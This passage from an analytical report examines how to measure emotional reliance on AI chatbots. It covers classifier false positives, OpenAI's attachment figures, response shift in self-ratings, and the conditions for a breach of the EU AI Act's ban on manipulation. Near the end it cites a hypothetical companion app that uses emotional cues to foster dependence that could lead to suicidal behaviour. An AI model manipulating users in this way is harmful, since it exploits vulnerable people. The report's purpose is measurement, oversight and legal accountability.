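As with the AI judge of severe distortion, false flags can outnumber correct ones when a harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations show severe emotional reliance, and a classifier catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 99.5% of the rest (its specificity). It will make 900 correct flags and 4,995 false ones. It flags 0.59% of the conversations, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flags are correct.

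If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged rate and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate:

(0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%

This correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless conversations and the developer still assumed 0.5%, the estimate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. People would have to check about 19,000 harmless conversations to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

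Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads the flagged conversations will find severe reliance in about one in seven, instead of one in a thousand, so the classifier is very useful for deciding what to read. It would be a very poor basis for automatically restricting people's accounts, since 85% of the flagged conversations don't show severe reliance.

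### What the published rates can support

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the first figure represents about 1.2 million people. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases, but it didn't publish the detector's error rates. If it had simply counted the flags from a detector like the one above, only about 180,000 of the 1.2 million would be correct.

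The weekly rate also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs of attachment every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week.

Other published figures measure different things. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey of adults who use generative AI. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story about a leaked document.

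| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (OpenAI) | Signs of heightened attachment | ChatGPT messages |
| 0.15% (OpenAI) | Signs of heightened attachment | Users active in a given week |
| About 15% (Faisal) | Requests for life advice | ChatGPT conversations |
| Nearly a third (Gawel) | Any use for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Adults who use generative AI |

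The largest figure is about a thousand times the smallest, but all four could be accurate because they measure different things. Asking for advice after a break-up, for example, isn't dependence. OpenAI's definition of concerning use includes exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so it may leave out people who are strongly attached but doing fine. Sharma and colleagues' rate of severe attachment, about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations, uses another definition and unit.

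These rates are good evidence that signs of strong attachment appear in a small minority of messages, though a small minority of a huge user base is still a lot of people. The MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* likewise found no emotional cues in the vast majority of conversations, and found that the cues were concentrated in a small group of heavy users. The rates can't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment, or that it makes people more attached than Claude does.

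A detector that reads single messages may also miss dependence that develops gradually. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that only become clear over time, but that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

### Comparing years and groups

OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with its earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. A developer can deal with this by running the old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations. If the old one flags 0.15% of users and the new one flags 0.20%, then a figure of 0.18% from the new classifier a year later is a fall from 0.20%, although it looks like a rise from 0.15%.

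Classifiers can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% among both English and Polish speakers, but specificity is 99.5% in English and 99.0% in Polish. The classifier will flag 0.59% of the English conversations and 1.09% of the Polish ones, so Polish speakers will seem almost twice as reliant.

Questionnaires can also mislead because people may change the standard by which they judge themselves. Dana might rate her independence at 7 out of 10 before she gets a chatbot and again a year later, although she has stopped drafting her own messages. By then, she may think that choosing between two drafts counts as writing. Health researchers call this response shift. Coaching can have the opposite effect if it teaches people to expect more of themselves, because they may then rate themselves lower even as they become more independent.

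One remedy is to have Dana also rate a fictional colleague who has a chatbot draft every message and then edits the drafts. If she gives the colleague 4 the first time and 6 the second, her standard has loosened by about 2 points. Her own rating was 3 points above the colleague's and is now 1 point above. The same method can compare teenagers who grew up with chatbots to people who worked without them for decades. It assumes people judge the colleague by the same standard they use for themselves, which may not be true.

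On a reflective scale, tests of measurement invariance over time can detect a shift in respondents' standards that affects only some items, because answers to those items change more than the other answers would predict. The tests can't detect a shift that changes every answer in proportion to its loading, because a real change in dependence would produce the same pattern. A composite doesn't allow even this partial check, because its indicators can change separately. If Dana is asked how many messages she wrote without AI last week, her answer depends less on her standards, as long as the question defines "without AI".

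### Matching the use to the evidence

| Use | What to report | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research into causes and effects | A tested reflective scale, or separate components | An independent measure of the construct, and trials |
| Monitoring a product | A total with its components | Known error rates, and an overlap whenever the classifier changes |
| Deciding on a release | Components with floors | Unseen tests, margins for error, and a link to effects on users |
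| Showing a legal breach | Facts about each legal condition | A causal link from the technique to the harm |

Monitoring can rely on weaker evidence than a release decision, because a false alarm may take only a few hours to review. Monitoring and pre-release tests also complement each other. The civil society project CADE reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories how data on real-world use could supplement those tests.

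For releases, the code of practice requires signatories to show, with a safety margin, that each systemic risk is acceptable as well as the overall risk, so a low risk of cyberattacks can't make up for a high risk of manipulation. Within a single risk, the code accepts a risk score among other formats. If low values can offset high ones in that score, the total could still hide a serious problem.

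The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) objects that this wording is too abstract to act on and calls for the code to name concrete threats, such as messages that discourage people from voting. Under this wording, two developers could build very different indices and both say they had covered the risk. Dana's dependence on her chatbot probably falls outside the definition. But the code lists public mental health among the examples developers should draw on when they look for other systemic risks, so widespread emotional dependence might qualify as one of those.

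### Whether a composite could show a breach

The AI Act itself bans some manipulation, and that ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Germany's regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

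1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a fifth condition. The manipulation does not have to be intentional.

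An average is the wrong way to combine conditions that must all hold. Suppose an auditor scores technique, distortion and harm from 0 to 100 and counts each condition as met at 50 or above. One system scores 95, 90 and 10, for an average of 65, but doesn't meet the harm condition. Another scores 55 on all three and meets every condition, although its average is lower.

Taking the lowest score would fix the ranking but not establish the causal link. If a chatbot deceived some users while others came to harm for unrelated reasons, all three scores could be high even though no deceived user was harmed. The guidelines also exclude harm from outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life.

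The law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Significant harm is judged case by case, based on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. In the consumer law on which the guidelines draw, the test of whether a practice would mislead an average consumer "is not a statistical test", so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people were affected. A developer therefore can't show that a system is lawful just by showing that its rate of manipulation is low. However, the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

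The separate measurements can still help prove a case. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Transcripts could show the cues, a randomised trial could show that they increase dependence and change what people decide, and clinical records could show the harm. A high dependence score would support only part of that argument, because people can also come to depend on an honest, useful chatbot.
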